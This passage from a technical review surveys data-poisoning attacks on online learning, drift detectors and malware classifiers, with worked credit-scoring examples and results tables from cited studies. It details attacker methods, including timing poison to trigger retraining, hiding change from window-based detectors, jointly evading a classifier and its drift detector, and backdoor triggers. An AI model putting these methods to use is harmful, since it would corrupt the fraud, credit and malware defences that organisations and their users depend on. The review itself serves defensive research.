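| Online learning | Poisoned last batch only | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Online learning | Preparation, then poisoned last batch | 81.2% | 70.1% |
| Federated learning | Poisoned last batch only | 83.4% | 72.1% |
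| Federated learning | Preparation, then clean last batch | 82.1% | 27.7% |

The paper's headline result, the fall to 27.7%, comes from simulated federated learning, where the attacker changes the gradients directly. In online learning the attacker can change only the images, and only slightly, so the damage is much smaller. The online attack in the table altered every image in each batch during preparation. When it altered only a tenth of them, the last batch lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points.

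The attack should be harder on a table because it spreads tiny changes over thousands of pixels, whereas a loan record has few columns, some of them categorical or fixed by a formula. The attacker also needs to know the model's exact weights throughout. Still, lenders that rely on accuracy alone could miss such an attack, because accuracy can stay normal while someone prepares the model for a bad update.

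### Limits on the worst possible damage

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against new ones, so some researchers try to prove a limit on the damage from any attack. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) did this for an attacker who supplies a fixed share of records and can react to every update.

The simplest case is a running estimate of an average, $w_{t+1} = (1-\eta)w_t + \eta z_t$, with step size $\eta$. Suppose genuine payments average 100 dollars, and an attacker supplies 5% of records, all for 1,100 dollars. The estimate settles around $0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 1{,}100 = 150$ dollars. A smaller step size makes the estimate fluctuate less but doesn't remove the 50-dollar error. To reduce that error, the lender has to limit how extreme a record can be, or how many records one person can submit.

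For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the model's long-run average error under any such attack. A developer can choose the step size and the strength of regularisation to balance this limit against performance on clean data. In tests on images with 1% to 5% of records poisoned, the error under known attacks always stayed below the limit. They did not test tabular data, but the method applies to any linear classifier with bounded features, so it would cover a simple credit model.

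Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, take a different approach and change the learning algorithm. They measure regret, the learner's total error minus that of a fixed model $u$ chosen with hindsight. If $G$ is the largest possible gradient and $k$ measures the total corruption, their guarantee grows in proportion to

$$\lVert u \rVert\, G\, (\sqrt{T} + k).$$

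For a million records, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. If each poisoned record adds about one unit to $k$, then poisoning 1,000 records, or 0.1% of the stream, weakens the guarantee only by a factor of two. Poisoning 10% of the stream weakens it by a factor of about 100.

If a filter's cut-off is fixed, an attacker who knows it can keep poisoned records just inside it. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) therefore treats the choice of how much extreme data to discard as a game between the attacker and the defender, so the filter can respond to the attacker.

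### A test on network traffic

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned five tree-based learners that update as tabular traffic records from internet-connected devices arrive. One attack flipped the labels of a share of the records. They defended the learners with a form of adversarial training that makes an attacked copy of each incoming batch and trains on both the copy and the original. The table shows accuracy with none, 40% and all of the labels flipped.

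| Learner | No defence: 0 / 40 / 100% flipped | With defence: 0 / 40 / 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2 / 94.2 / 5.8% | 5.8 / 5.8 / 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2 / 94.2 / 5.8% | 94.2 / 5.8 / 70.3% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2 / 83.9 / 5.8% | 12.3 / 7.6 / 5.8% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8 / 19.1 / 5.8% | 42.9 / 29.6 / 54.3% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6 / 28.6 / 5.5% | 11.2 / 15.3 / 90.6% |

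The reported figures suggest that the defence is ineffective, although Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that it is effective, if uneven across learners. An accuracy of 94.2% appears repeatedly, and the accompanying precision and F1-scores are exactly those of a model that always predicts the more common label. Three of the five learners had apparently learned only to do this even before the attack. The best defended F1-score under the full attack is 0.904, lower than the 0.914 that such a model gets.

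The defence may also have poisoned the training data by adding flipped labels to it. With only two possible labels, these would have been wrong when there was no attack and correct when the attacker had already flipped every label. This would explain why Streaming Random Patches scored 11.2% without an attack and 90.6% under the strongest one.

A second attack added random noise to the features and did much less harm. Even with noise in every record, all five undefended learners stayed above 93% accuracy. The researchers ran each test once and list repeated runs as future work. The study shows that flipped labels can quickly ruin some streaming learners, but it is poor evidence that the defence works.

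### Attackers who can only add records

A fraudster can make payments but usually can't edit other people's, which requires access to the bank's systems or to the source of its data. Many attacks above, including those of Wang and Chaudhuri and of Zhang and colleagues, assume this access. Wang and colleagues (2019) studied a weaker attacker who only adds records and, in the fully online version, can't choose when. This attacker still did serious damage on the hard problems.

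That attacker still chooses its own labels, unless the lender uses a labelling oracle. In practice, the label usually comes from an investigator or a loan's outcome. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) studies an attacker who contributes network traffic records without controlling their labels. The attacker has only query access to the model and wants it to classify malicious traffic as benign.

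Correctly labelled records can still poison a model. Suppose a fraud detector treats payments from new devices as suspicious. A fraudster could make hundreds of small, genuine payments from new devices, which the bank would correctly label legitimate. The model would learn to treat new devices as less suspicious, and the fraudster could then use one for a large theft. Each record is feasible because the payment really happened. The payments also cost the fraudster money, so limits on new accounts and on the number of payments from each would help.

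An attacker sometimes has partial control over the label. For example, if a bank labels a payment legitimate unless someone disputes it, a fraudster who pays from an account they control can get that label by not disputing the payment.

### Labels that arrive late or never

The attacks above assume that the label arrives with the record. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) calls this immediate latency, and distinguishes it from delayed labels and labels that never arrive. Examples of delayed labels in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) include fraud, which a bank confirms after a dispute, and loan default, which can happen months after the decision.

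Delayed labels make precise timing harder for the attacker. A poisoned record changes the model only when its label arrives, and by then other records will have changed the weights. Zhang and colleagues' planner would have to track every record still waiting for a label and predict when each label will arrive. Delay would weaken an attack that depends on an exact sequence, such as accumulative poisoning, more than one that needs a steady push in one direction.

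But delay also hurts the defender. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a blind period in which a risk model can get worse before the labels reveal it. If fraud takes 60 days to confirm, a poisoned detector could miss payments for two months before its measured accuracy falls. (Drift detectors that rely on labels have the same problem.)

Poisoning can last when some labels never arrive. A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In the loan example, the two poisoned records moved the weight to −0.440, and two clean records then brought it back to 0.131. But with a weight of −0.440, the model predicts that the applicants in both clean records will default. If the lender rejects them, it never gets their labels, and the weight stays at −0.440. An attacker who can make the model reject a group of good customers therefore also keeps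 the lender from getting the records that would correct the model.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a related problem theoretically. An attacker adds correctly labelled records, and the learner may decline to predict when unsure. In the setting the paper calls censored feedback, the learner sees a label only if it makes a prediction, so it gets less information the more often it declines.

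A lender can get some of the missing labels by accepting a small random share of the applicants its model would reject. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* includes this kind of random auditing in its analysis of incomplete feedback. The lender will lose money on some of these loans, but if it accepted one in 20 of these applicants, clean records like the two in the example would still reach the model, and the attacker would have to keep adding poison to hold the weight down.

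## Hiding or faking change in a data stream to mislead drift detectors

Besides poisoning a model's weights directly, an attacker can mislead the drift detector that monitors the model's data stream for change. This gives the attacker some control over when the model retrains and on which records.

### What drift detectors measure

One kind of detector tracks the model's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) signals drift when the error rate rises well above its lowest level so far. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) instead tracks how many records pass between one error and the next, which makes it better at catching gradual change. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give its rule. If $m_t$ is the average distance between errors and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation, EDDM computes

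$$\frac{m_t + 2\sigma_t}{m_{\max} + 2\sigma_{\max}},$$

where the bottom line is the highest value the top line has reached. A ratio below 0.95 is a warning, and a ratio below 0.90 signals drift. Suppose a model at its best makes an error every 20 records on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the bottom line is 40. If the average later falls to 17 and the standard deviation to 9, the top line is 35 and the ratio is 0.875, which signals drift.

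The other kind of detector compares two windows of data, usually an older one and a recent one. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, splits it into an older and a newer part, and signals drift if their averages differ by more than chance would explain. The values are often the model's errors, so ADWIN belongs partly to both kinds. Other tests compare the features themselves, for example incomes in the last 100 applications with those in the 100 before.

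Drift tests that use only features need no labels, so a lender can run them without waiting months for loan outcomes. But these tests can't detect a change in how features relate to labels, as Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma*. If a recession makes people with the same incomes default more often, a test on incomes alone will miss the change.

### What an alarm sets off

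A typical system starts storing recent records when its drift detector issues a warning, and replaces the model with one trained on those records when the detector signals drift. This can happen without human involvement. In *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models*, a phishing detector measured a shift 18 seconds after researchers introduced disguised web addresses. It then retrained on recent data, including the new addresses, and redeployed itself in 27 seconds.

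Fast retraining helps against a new phishing campaign, but it also strengthens poisoning attacks. Suppose an attacker has inserted 250 false records into a lender's history of 100,000, making up 0.25% of the total. If a drift alarm makes the lender retrain on only the latest 1,000 records, and these include all 250 false ones, their share rises to 25%.

Drift detectors therefore give an attacker several new goals. The first three below come from *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020).

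- The attacker can fake a change while the real data is stable, so that the system replaces a good model with one trained on false records.
- During a real change, the attacker can send records that contradict it, so that the model adapts slowly or not at all.
- If the lender pays experts to label only the most informative records, the attacker can send records that look new and use up the budget. This works even if the experts label every record correctly.
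- The attacker can hide a real change, so that nobody investigates it.

*Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* demonstrates a faked change on a physical device. The attacker used a speaker to disturb an acceleration sensor. The measured drift gradually rose past the alarm threshold, and the system trained an additional model on the disturbed data. The system kept this model alongside the original after the attacker turned the speaker off, so it would presumably classify similar disturbances as normal.

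A change can also escape notice because the model learns quickly. Some monitors add up excess errors and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For example, a model's error rate might jump by 33 percentage points. If the monitor has a tolerance of one point and a threshold of 50, the alarm takes about $50/0.32 \approx 156$ records. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Blind Spot Paradox* with a forest of decision trees that automatically replaces outdated trees. The monitor missed the change in all 100 runs because the forest relearned before enough errors added up. When the researchers stopped the forest from replacing trees, the monitor caught the change in 49 runs.

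Poisoned data could have the same effect that Minato and colleagues described, although they didn't study attacks. A model that quickly learns false labels soon predicts them, so a monitor that checks predictions against those labels finds few errors.

### Isolated false records and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk divide attacks on drifting streams into two types. In one, the instance-based attack, the attacker inserts isolated corrupted records, for example by flipping the labels of unrelated loans. The attacker needs little knowledge of the data, and the records may be hard to trace if they come from many sources. An outlier filter may catch some of them.

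In a concept-based attack, the poisoned records form a coherent group. For instance, an attacker might insert 250 records of self-employed applicants with incomes near $38,000 and loans near $20,000, all marked as repaid, even though most such borrowers default. An outlier filter would probably accept these records because they resemble each other and each one is plausible. The attacker needs to know the real data well enough to design such a group.

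According to Korycki and Krawczyk, isolated records can hinder adaptation but don't cause false alarms, while false concepts can do both. The first part of this seems too strong. If a model is wrong on 5% of records and an attacker starts flipping 10% of the labels in a two-class problem, the measured error rate rises to

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 95\% = 14\%.$$

An error-based detector could easily mistake such a jump for drift.

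### A detector built to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk also designed a detector meant to follow real change and ignore poison. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress records and then reconstruct them. If $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the reconstructed features and label probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the reconstruction error is

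$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2 + \sum_k (y_k - \tilde{y}_k)^2}.$$

The error is low for familiar records. The detector averages the error over batches of 25 to 100 records and fits a trend to the averages. It signals drift if a statistical test finds that the trend up to one batch doesn't help forecast the next.

Two protections limit the influence of poisoned records on the network. A robust form of gradient descent reduces the effect of records with extreme errors, and a set of gates switches off inputs that look corrupted. Both protect only the detector, so the classifier can still learn from poisoned records, although better-timed retraining may limit the damage.

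The researchers tested the detector on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million records. Six streams were artificial, and the real ones included network intrusions and traffic from hijacked household devices. They ran two attacks on each stream. One flipped 5% to 25% of labels at random, and the other inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 records each. They repeated the tests with only 5% to 30% of records labelled. The table shows scores averaged over the 12 streams, with higher scores being better. WSTD, which compares two windows, was the best of the five standard detectors, and EDDM was the weakest.

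| Detector | Flipped labels, all records labelled | False concepts, all records labelled | Flipped labels, few records labelled | False concepts, few records labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| WSTD | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Robust detector | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The robust detector ranked first on all 12 streams in every setting. Its two protections, the gates and robust gradient descent, account for most of the advantage. Removing both cut its average score against false concepts from 0.70 to 0.35 over full and sparse labelling combined. The gates helped more against false concepts, and robust gradient descent helped more against flipped labels.

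It is unclear what the scores measure. The paper calls them "Relative Loss of Robustness" and defines them as the share of performance that an attack destroys, so lower should be better, but it treats higher as better. The scores may instead be the share of performance that survived. The formula for combining the five attack levels also divides by five one time too many, so no score could exceed 0.2. The *Lukasz Korycki* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists a two-page correction to the journal version from 2024, which is worth checking for the exact figures.

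The damage from false concepts is also surprisingly large. Even 100 of them add up to only 25,000 records, or between 0.3% and 2.5% of a stream, yet Korycki and Krawczyk report that the standard detectors ended up worse than random guessing. If the false concepts were evenly spaced, there would be at least 10,000 genuine records between them, which should give a model time to recover. Korycki and Krawczyk also say they made the false concepts with the generators for the corresponding streams, but the six real streams have no generators.

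The ranking of the detectors is probably more reliable than the size of the differences between them. But the attacks were not designed to fool the new detector, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who understands it.

### Change that window comparisons can't detect

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) studies an attacker who wants to prevent the detector from signalling drift. Suppose a detector compares the latest 100 records with the previous 100, and a stream alternates between 50 records from distribution A and 50 from distribution B. For a lender, A might be salaried applicants and B self-employed ones.

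Any 100 consecutive records then contain exactly 50 from A and 50 from B. For example, records 21 to 120 contain 30 from A, then 50 from B, then 20 from A. When the window moves forward by one, it loses record 21 and gains record 121, both from A. The two windows always have the same mix, so the detector finds no difference between them, even though the source of the data changes every 50 records.

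The theorem by Hinder and colleagues describes all such streams. Let $f(t)$ be the share of records that come from A at time $t$, with the rest from B. Assume that records arrive at a steady rate, that there is enough data to remove sampling error, and that the detector notices any difference between the two windows' overall distributions. The detector then misses the change exactly when

$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f(t)\,dt$$

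for every pair of windows $W_1$ and $W_2$ that it compares. In other words, the average mix must be the same in both. For streams that aren't mixtures of two distributions, the same condition must hold for the share of every type of record, such as applicants with incomes below 30,000 dollars.

What a detector misses therefore depends on its windows. The table shows this for a current window of 100 records.

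| What the detector compares the current window with | Changes it misses |
|---|---|
| The 100 records just before it | Any pattern that repeats every 100 records |
| A fixed set of early records | Any later pattern that repeats every 100 records and has the same average mix as the early records |
| All earlier records | Any change within the initial set, if the mix then stays constant at that set's average |

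These gaps exist even if the detector checks after every record. If it checks only once per block of records, an attacker can hide any change inside a block.

Detectors can also miss drift when they use a weak measure of difference. Some tests, for example, compare only one column at a time. Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes and ask for large loans, while the other half have low incomes and ask for small ones. If the two groups swap loan sizes, low earners now ask for large loans, but each column keeps the same distribution, so the test detects no change.

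### The 500-run experiment

Hinder and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial streams of 1,000 records, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. In each run, they recorded the smallest p-value the detector's test produced. A value near zero means the detector found a clear difference.

| Stream | Fixed first 100 | Fixed first 150 | All earlier, from 100 | All earlier, from 150 | Previous 100 |
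|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 records | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Random for 100 records, then constant | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Random for 150 records, then constant | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Random for 100 records, then repeats | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Random for 150 records, then repeats | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |

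For the repeating stream in the first row, the smallest p-value was usually between 0.28 and 0.63 with a fixed reference of 100 records, and close to zero with a reference of 150. The alternating stream described above shows why. Its first 100 records are half A and half B, like every later window of 100. Its first 150 records are two-thirds A, so every later window differs from that reference. A growing reference also detects the pattern, because it is two-thirds A when it reaches 150 records.

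The high p-values could be a sign of the attack. A detector that runs hundreds of tests on a stable, unmanipulated stream would normally get a few low p-values by chance. The attacker's stream doesn't produce them because its windows match more closely than random samples would. A defender could therefore look for windows that are too similar, although Hinder and colleagues did not test this.

### Combining detectors and testing one window

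A detector that compares data with the previous 100 records misses only patterns that repeat every 100 records, while one that compares data with all earlier records misses only streams that become constant after the initial period. To evade both, an attacker needs a stream that meets both conditions, and such a stream must have been constant from the start. In theory, the two detectors together therefore catch every change, and they caught all five streams in the experiment.

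Using two window lengths doesn't always catch a repeating pattern. Detectors that compare adjacent windows of 100 and 70 records both miss a pattern that repeats every 10 records, because 10 divides both lengths. Each extra detector also adds false alarms, which cost money and may lead staff to ignore real alarms.

Another solution is to look for change within one window. In a window with 50 records from A followed by 50 from B, a record's position predicts its source, so a test that uses the order of records can find the change. Hinder and colleagues state that such tests are not vulnerable to attacks on the choice of windows. An attacker could switch between A and B faster, but a stream that switches with every record is hard to tell from an ordinary mixture and may be less useful to the attacker.

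The attack is also harder to start than the theorem might suggest, because the pattern has to exist from the beginning. If a lender's stream has long come entirely from A and an attacker then begins to alternate between A and B, the first windows with records from B will differ from the earlier ones. The attacker also has to control the order of most records, while a fraudster usually controls only their own records. Hinder and colleagues caution that the attack may be numerically unstable.

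The same gaps can be useful to a defender. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings in adjacent windows. The detector flagged weekends when the windows were one day long, but one-week windows made it ignore the weekly cycle and mainly detect the leak. However, if someone draws off water every Saturday, the withdrawals may eventually become part of the cycle that the detector ignores.

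### Attackers who adapt to a deployed model

Attackers can also cause drift without tampering with the training data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) studies attackers who send test records to a deployed model, learn which ones it accepts, and send many variations of those. Only the malicious records change, and they change in response to the model.

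This can defeat MD3, an earlier detector by the same researchers. MD3 works without labels by counting the records the model is uncertain about. An attacker can train a copy of the model on its answers to the test records, then discard any attack the copy is uncertain about. The real model misclassifies the remaining attacks with high confidence, so MD3 does not count them.

Sethi and Kantardzic's solution is to leave some informative features out of the model that attackers can probe and use them in a hidden second model. Suppose legitimate records have the features $(1, 1)$ and malicious ones have $(0, 0)$. If the exposed model uses both features, an attacker can learn to send $(1, 1)$, which is identical to a legitimate record. If it uses only the first, it accepts both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the attacker can't learn from its predictions that the second feature matters. The hidden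 model, which uses only the second feature, will reject $(1, 0)$.

Their system splits the features between a visible model, which makes the predictions, and a hidden one. If the two start to disagree unusually often, the system requests labels for a batch of records. It retrains only if the labels confirm that accuracy has fallen. The table shows accuracy over streams with one and with five simulated attacks.

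| Data | Attacks | No retraining | MD3 | Hidden model | Every record labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 1 | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Phishing pages | 5 | 50.7% | 62.4% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 1 | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 5 | 54.8% | 54.9% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

The hidden model performed almost as well with labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the records as it would have with labels for all of them. Disagreements between the models also help identify which records to label. In a test on artificial data, a tenth of the records were malicious and the experts could label a tenth of each batch. Selecting records at random gave a training set that was 10% malicious. Drawing up to half of the set from records on which the models disagreed raised the malicious share to 43%.

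These results are promising, but the simulated attacker didn't know that the hidden model existed. An attacker who copies a complete legitimate record, including features that seem irrelevant, could evade both models. The version in the table also splits the features again after each attack, which may reveal what was hidden. Keeping the original split avoids this but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average.

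An attacker could also set off false alarms to waste the system's labels. Each alarm in the single-attack tests used 500 labels. If a lender can afford 5,000 a month, ten false alarms would leave it with none to check a real attack later that month.

### Robustness against adaptation

A detector that is hard to fool may also be slow to accept real change. Korycki and Krawczyk note that a system can't treat all unfamiliar data as an attack, because it would never adapt. They expect data from a real change to make up a growing share of the stream, while poisoned data stays a small share and may come and go. This is a reasonable starting point, but a patient attacker can increase the poisoned share gradually, and some real changes are small or brief.

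Sometimes the records alone can't show whether a change is real or faked. For example, an attacker can poison a credit model by inserting records of high earners who defaulted. If a recession hits well-paid workers first, genuine records will look the same, and a filter that blocks the attack will also block the evidence of the recession.

One defense is to stop learning when the false-positive rate is too high. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) proposes collecting training data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false-positive rate before using the data. If the rate is too high, the system can switch off online training. This limits poisoning but also stops the model from following real change. An attacker who can cause enough false positives could therefore freeze the model.

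Another response is to retrain on a fixed schedule. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift alarms can rarely be verified in practice, because nobody knows when the true changes happened. On 11 data streams, they found that ordinary batch learning methods often did better than methods that react to drift. A fixed schedule prevents an attacker from triggering retraining, but the attacker can still send poison just before retraining is due. Retraining on all past records dilutes the poison, as in the example of 250 false records among 100,000, but it also dilutes the evidence of real change.

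*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that a defence that waits to measure drift always lags behind an attacker who chooses when to cause it. Attackers can also target the detector and the classifier together, which Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

Evidence from outside the stream can help. After an alarm, a lender could keep using the old model while training a new one, and switch only if the new one does better on loans whose outcomes staff have checked. An attacker would then have to corrupt the checked loans as well. But if outcomes take a year to arrive, the lender may have to use an outdated model in the meantime, so it would still need to decide how much unverified data to trust.

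## Attacks on malware and intrusion detectors that adapt to new data

Malware detectors go out of date quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on a year of apps, and its F1-score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of use. One reason is that malware authors respond to detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions to public scanning sites and revise them until no scanner raises an alarm.

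Security companies keep labelling new programs and retraining their classifiers on them. They combine these classifiers with a drift detector and human analysts, so an attacker may have to get past all three.

### How a new app reaches the training data

A typical system for Android apps works as follows.

1. Software extracts features from each new app without running it, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. (An intrusion detector instead summarises each network connection, for example by its length and number of packets.)
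2. A classifier predicts whether the app is malicious.
3. A drift detector ranks the apps by how unfamiliar they are. Some systems use the classifier's own uncertainty instead.
4. Analysts inspect and label the apps at the top of the ranking, up to a fixed number.
5. The company adds these apps to its training data and retrains the classifier, and often the drift detector too.

A company can retrain its malware classifier on a schedule or only after a drift alarm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares both designs with a model that never updates.

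An outsider can insert data at the first step, because anyone can upload an app to a store or a scanning site. If the app looks unfamiliar enough, the system sends it to the analysts and then to the training data. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could design apps to be selected this way. Even if the analysts label them all correctly, the apps could slowly shift the classifier until it accepts other malware. Chen and colleagues call defending against this an open problem.

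### Getting past the classifier and the drift detector together

In their study of malware drift detectors, Yang and colleagues tested attacks on the classifier and the drift detector at once. Analysts inspect the 500 most drifted files from a given month and block any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector leaves it out of the top 500.

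| | Windows programs (Bodmas) | Android apps (Androzoo) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training files | 4,741 malicious, 17,565 benign | 4,542 malicious, 40,947 benign |
| Files in the later month | 2,494 malicious, 3,718 benign | 406 malicious, 3,697 benign |
| Features | 2,381 | 16,978 |
| Features the attacker can change | 17 | Up to 500 of the 1,000 most informative |

The attacker knows a random tenth of the training files and trains substitute models on them. It then looks for a single edit that works on all malware. The edit can only increase feature values, because adding unused code is easy but removing code may break the program.

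Larger edits worked better against the classifier alone. On Windows programs, the attack's success rate was 77.7% when it could change each feature by a quarter of that feature's range, and 100% when it could change each by three quarters. On Android apps, the success rate rose from 72.1% with 50 changed features to 98.9% with 500. But when the attack also had to evade the drift detector, the success rate sometimes fell as the edits grew.

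### Why a larger edit can fail

The study used two drift detectors. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct its input from the compressed version. Its training also pulls files of the same class together. If $d_i$ is a file's distance from the centre of class $i$, $m_i$ is the median distance for training files in that class, and $b$ is a constant, the drift score is

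$$\min_i \frac{|d_i - m_i|}{b\, m_i}.$$

Transcendent instead measures how far a file is from the boundary between the classes. It computes the share of training files in the predicted class that are no farther inside the class than this file. It then multiplies this share by one minus the corresponding share for the other class, and a low result indicates drift.

Suppose the compressed version is a single number. Benign files lie within 3 of 0 and malware within 3 of 10, with a median distance of 1 in each class. The boundary is at 5, and $b = 1$. An attacker moves malware from 10 towards the benign side.

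| Size of edit | New position | Classifier's answer | CADE (high means drift) | Transcendent (low means drift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Malicious | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | Benign | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | Benign | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | −6 | Benign | 5 | 1 |

Neither drift detector flags the unedited malware, but the classifier detects it. An edit of 6 evades the classifier, but both detectors flag the file because it lies in the empty space between the classes. An edit of 10 evades the classifier and both detectors. An edit of 16 moves the file past the benign files, so CADE flags it, but Transcendent rates it as clearly benign.

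In the experiments, very large edits also became less effective against CADE, especially when the attacker designed them only to fool a classifier. Against Transcendent, the same edits could work better than edits aimed at the benign centre. Transcendent was much easier to evade when it measured distances inside the classifier instead of the autoencoder. This suggests that a defender should build the drift detector differently from the classifier, so that one edit is less likely to fool both.

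### When more poison makes a backdoor worse

Yang and colleagues also tested a backdoor that uses the same edit as its trigger. The attacker adds the edit to benign files and gets them into the training data with their correct labels.

The classifier accepted all Windows malware that carried the strongest trigger, both without poisoning and with 100 poisoned files. Poisoning seems to have helped more on Android apps with 50 changed features, where the success rate against the classifier rose from 72.1% without poisoning to 87.8% with 4,000 poisoned files.

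When the attack also had to evade the drift detector, adding more poison sometimes lowered the success rate. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which has to reconstruct each file. If many similar poisoned files are close to the benign centre, the autoencoder can't tell them apart, so it learns to move files with the trigger outwards. In one Windows test, the average distance between files with the trigger and the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. But the distance hardly changed when the attacker had designed the trigger with a substitute classifier, so this explanation doesn't cover every case.

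The study makes it easy to get poisoned files into the training set. Every file added in retraining comes from the attacker, and 4,000 files is eight times what the analysts inspect in a month. In a real system, the poisoned files would first have to look more drifted than the genuine new ones. The attacker would so need a trigger that looks unfamiliar before retraining and familiar afterwards, and nobody has tested how hard that is to make.

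### Attacking 30 months of retraining

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, followed the whole cycle for longer. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, had each detector select the 400 apps it was least certain about every month for labelling, and reported results from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker knows the model and adds up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app. An earlier project had extracted these pieces from real apps and recorded their effects on the features, so the edits are closer to working software than arbitrary changes to feature values would be.

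The table shows the share of malware that got past a detector after the attack, counting only malware that the detector would otherwise have caught. In the last two columns, the edited apps can be selected, labelled correctly and used for training.

| Detector | F1-score, no attack | Evaded, edited apps kept out of training | Evaded, attacker stops once the app passes | Evaded, attacker also tries to avoid the analysts |
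|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear model) | 0.305 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.381 | 100% | 80.7% | 82.9% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.375 | 100% | 55.4% | 49.5% |
| DRMD (neural network) | 0.436 | 100% | 26.0% | 20.7% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining therefore helped protect some detectors, because they learned from the analysts' labels what the edited malware looked like, but it did not help the linear model. The attacker gained little by also trying to avoid the analysts, and did slightly worse against the two neural networks. DeepDrebin's F1-score still fell from 0.375 to about 0.175 under both attacks.

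Retraining can also repair earlier damage, though slowly. McFadden, Kan and colleagues found in *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning* that poisoned Android classifiers recovered as analysts labelled new apps. In one setting, recovery took nine months on average.

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues designed, resists added code by construction. It converts each feature $s$ of an app into a list of numbers $\phi_j(s)$, keeps the largest value in each position, and adds these up with weights that can't be negative:

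$$\text{score} = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so adding benign code can't make malware look safer. The drawback is that the detector also can't use genuine signs that an app is benign. A similar model without the restriction on the weights reached an F1-score of 0.481.

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise code, and it has little bearing on poisoning. MalSets scored exactly the same with and without the attack, probably because the attacker found no useful edit and left the malware unchanged. An attacker who edited apps to corrupt the next training round might do better.

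### Making virus scanners supply the false label

Analysts can label only a small share of new apps, so many companies take labels from VirusTotal, a site that runs each file through dozens of antivirus programs. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can manipulate these labels. The researchers took a benign app and hid a tiny known-malicious file, in one case a 55-byte image, in a folder that common feature extractors ignore. The app did nothing harmful, but antivirus programs recognised the file.

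The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, which flagged all of them. On average, 13 of 62 antivirus programs flagged each app. As a control, the researchers repackaged 20,284 apps without the malicious file, and none was flagged. This is strong evidence that an outsider can change an app's label from benign to malicious.

The researchers simulated the next stage, in which a company trains on the poisoned apps, to avoid polluting public data. Poisoning 1% of about 32,000 training apps reduced the share of malware that a neural network caught from 54.9% to 43.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Boosted trees lost only 1.3 percentage points. In a targeted attack, five mislabelled variants of TikTok were enough to make three classifiers flag the real app as malware, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

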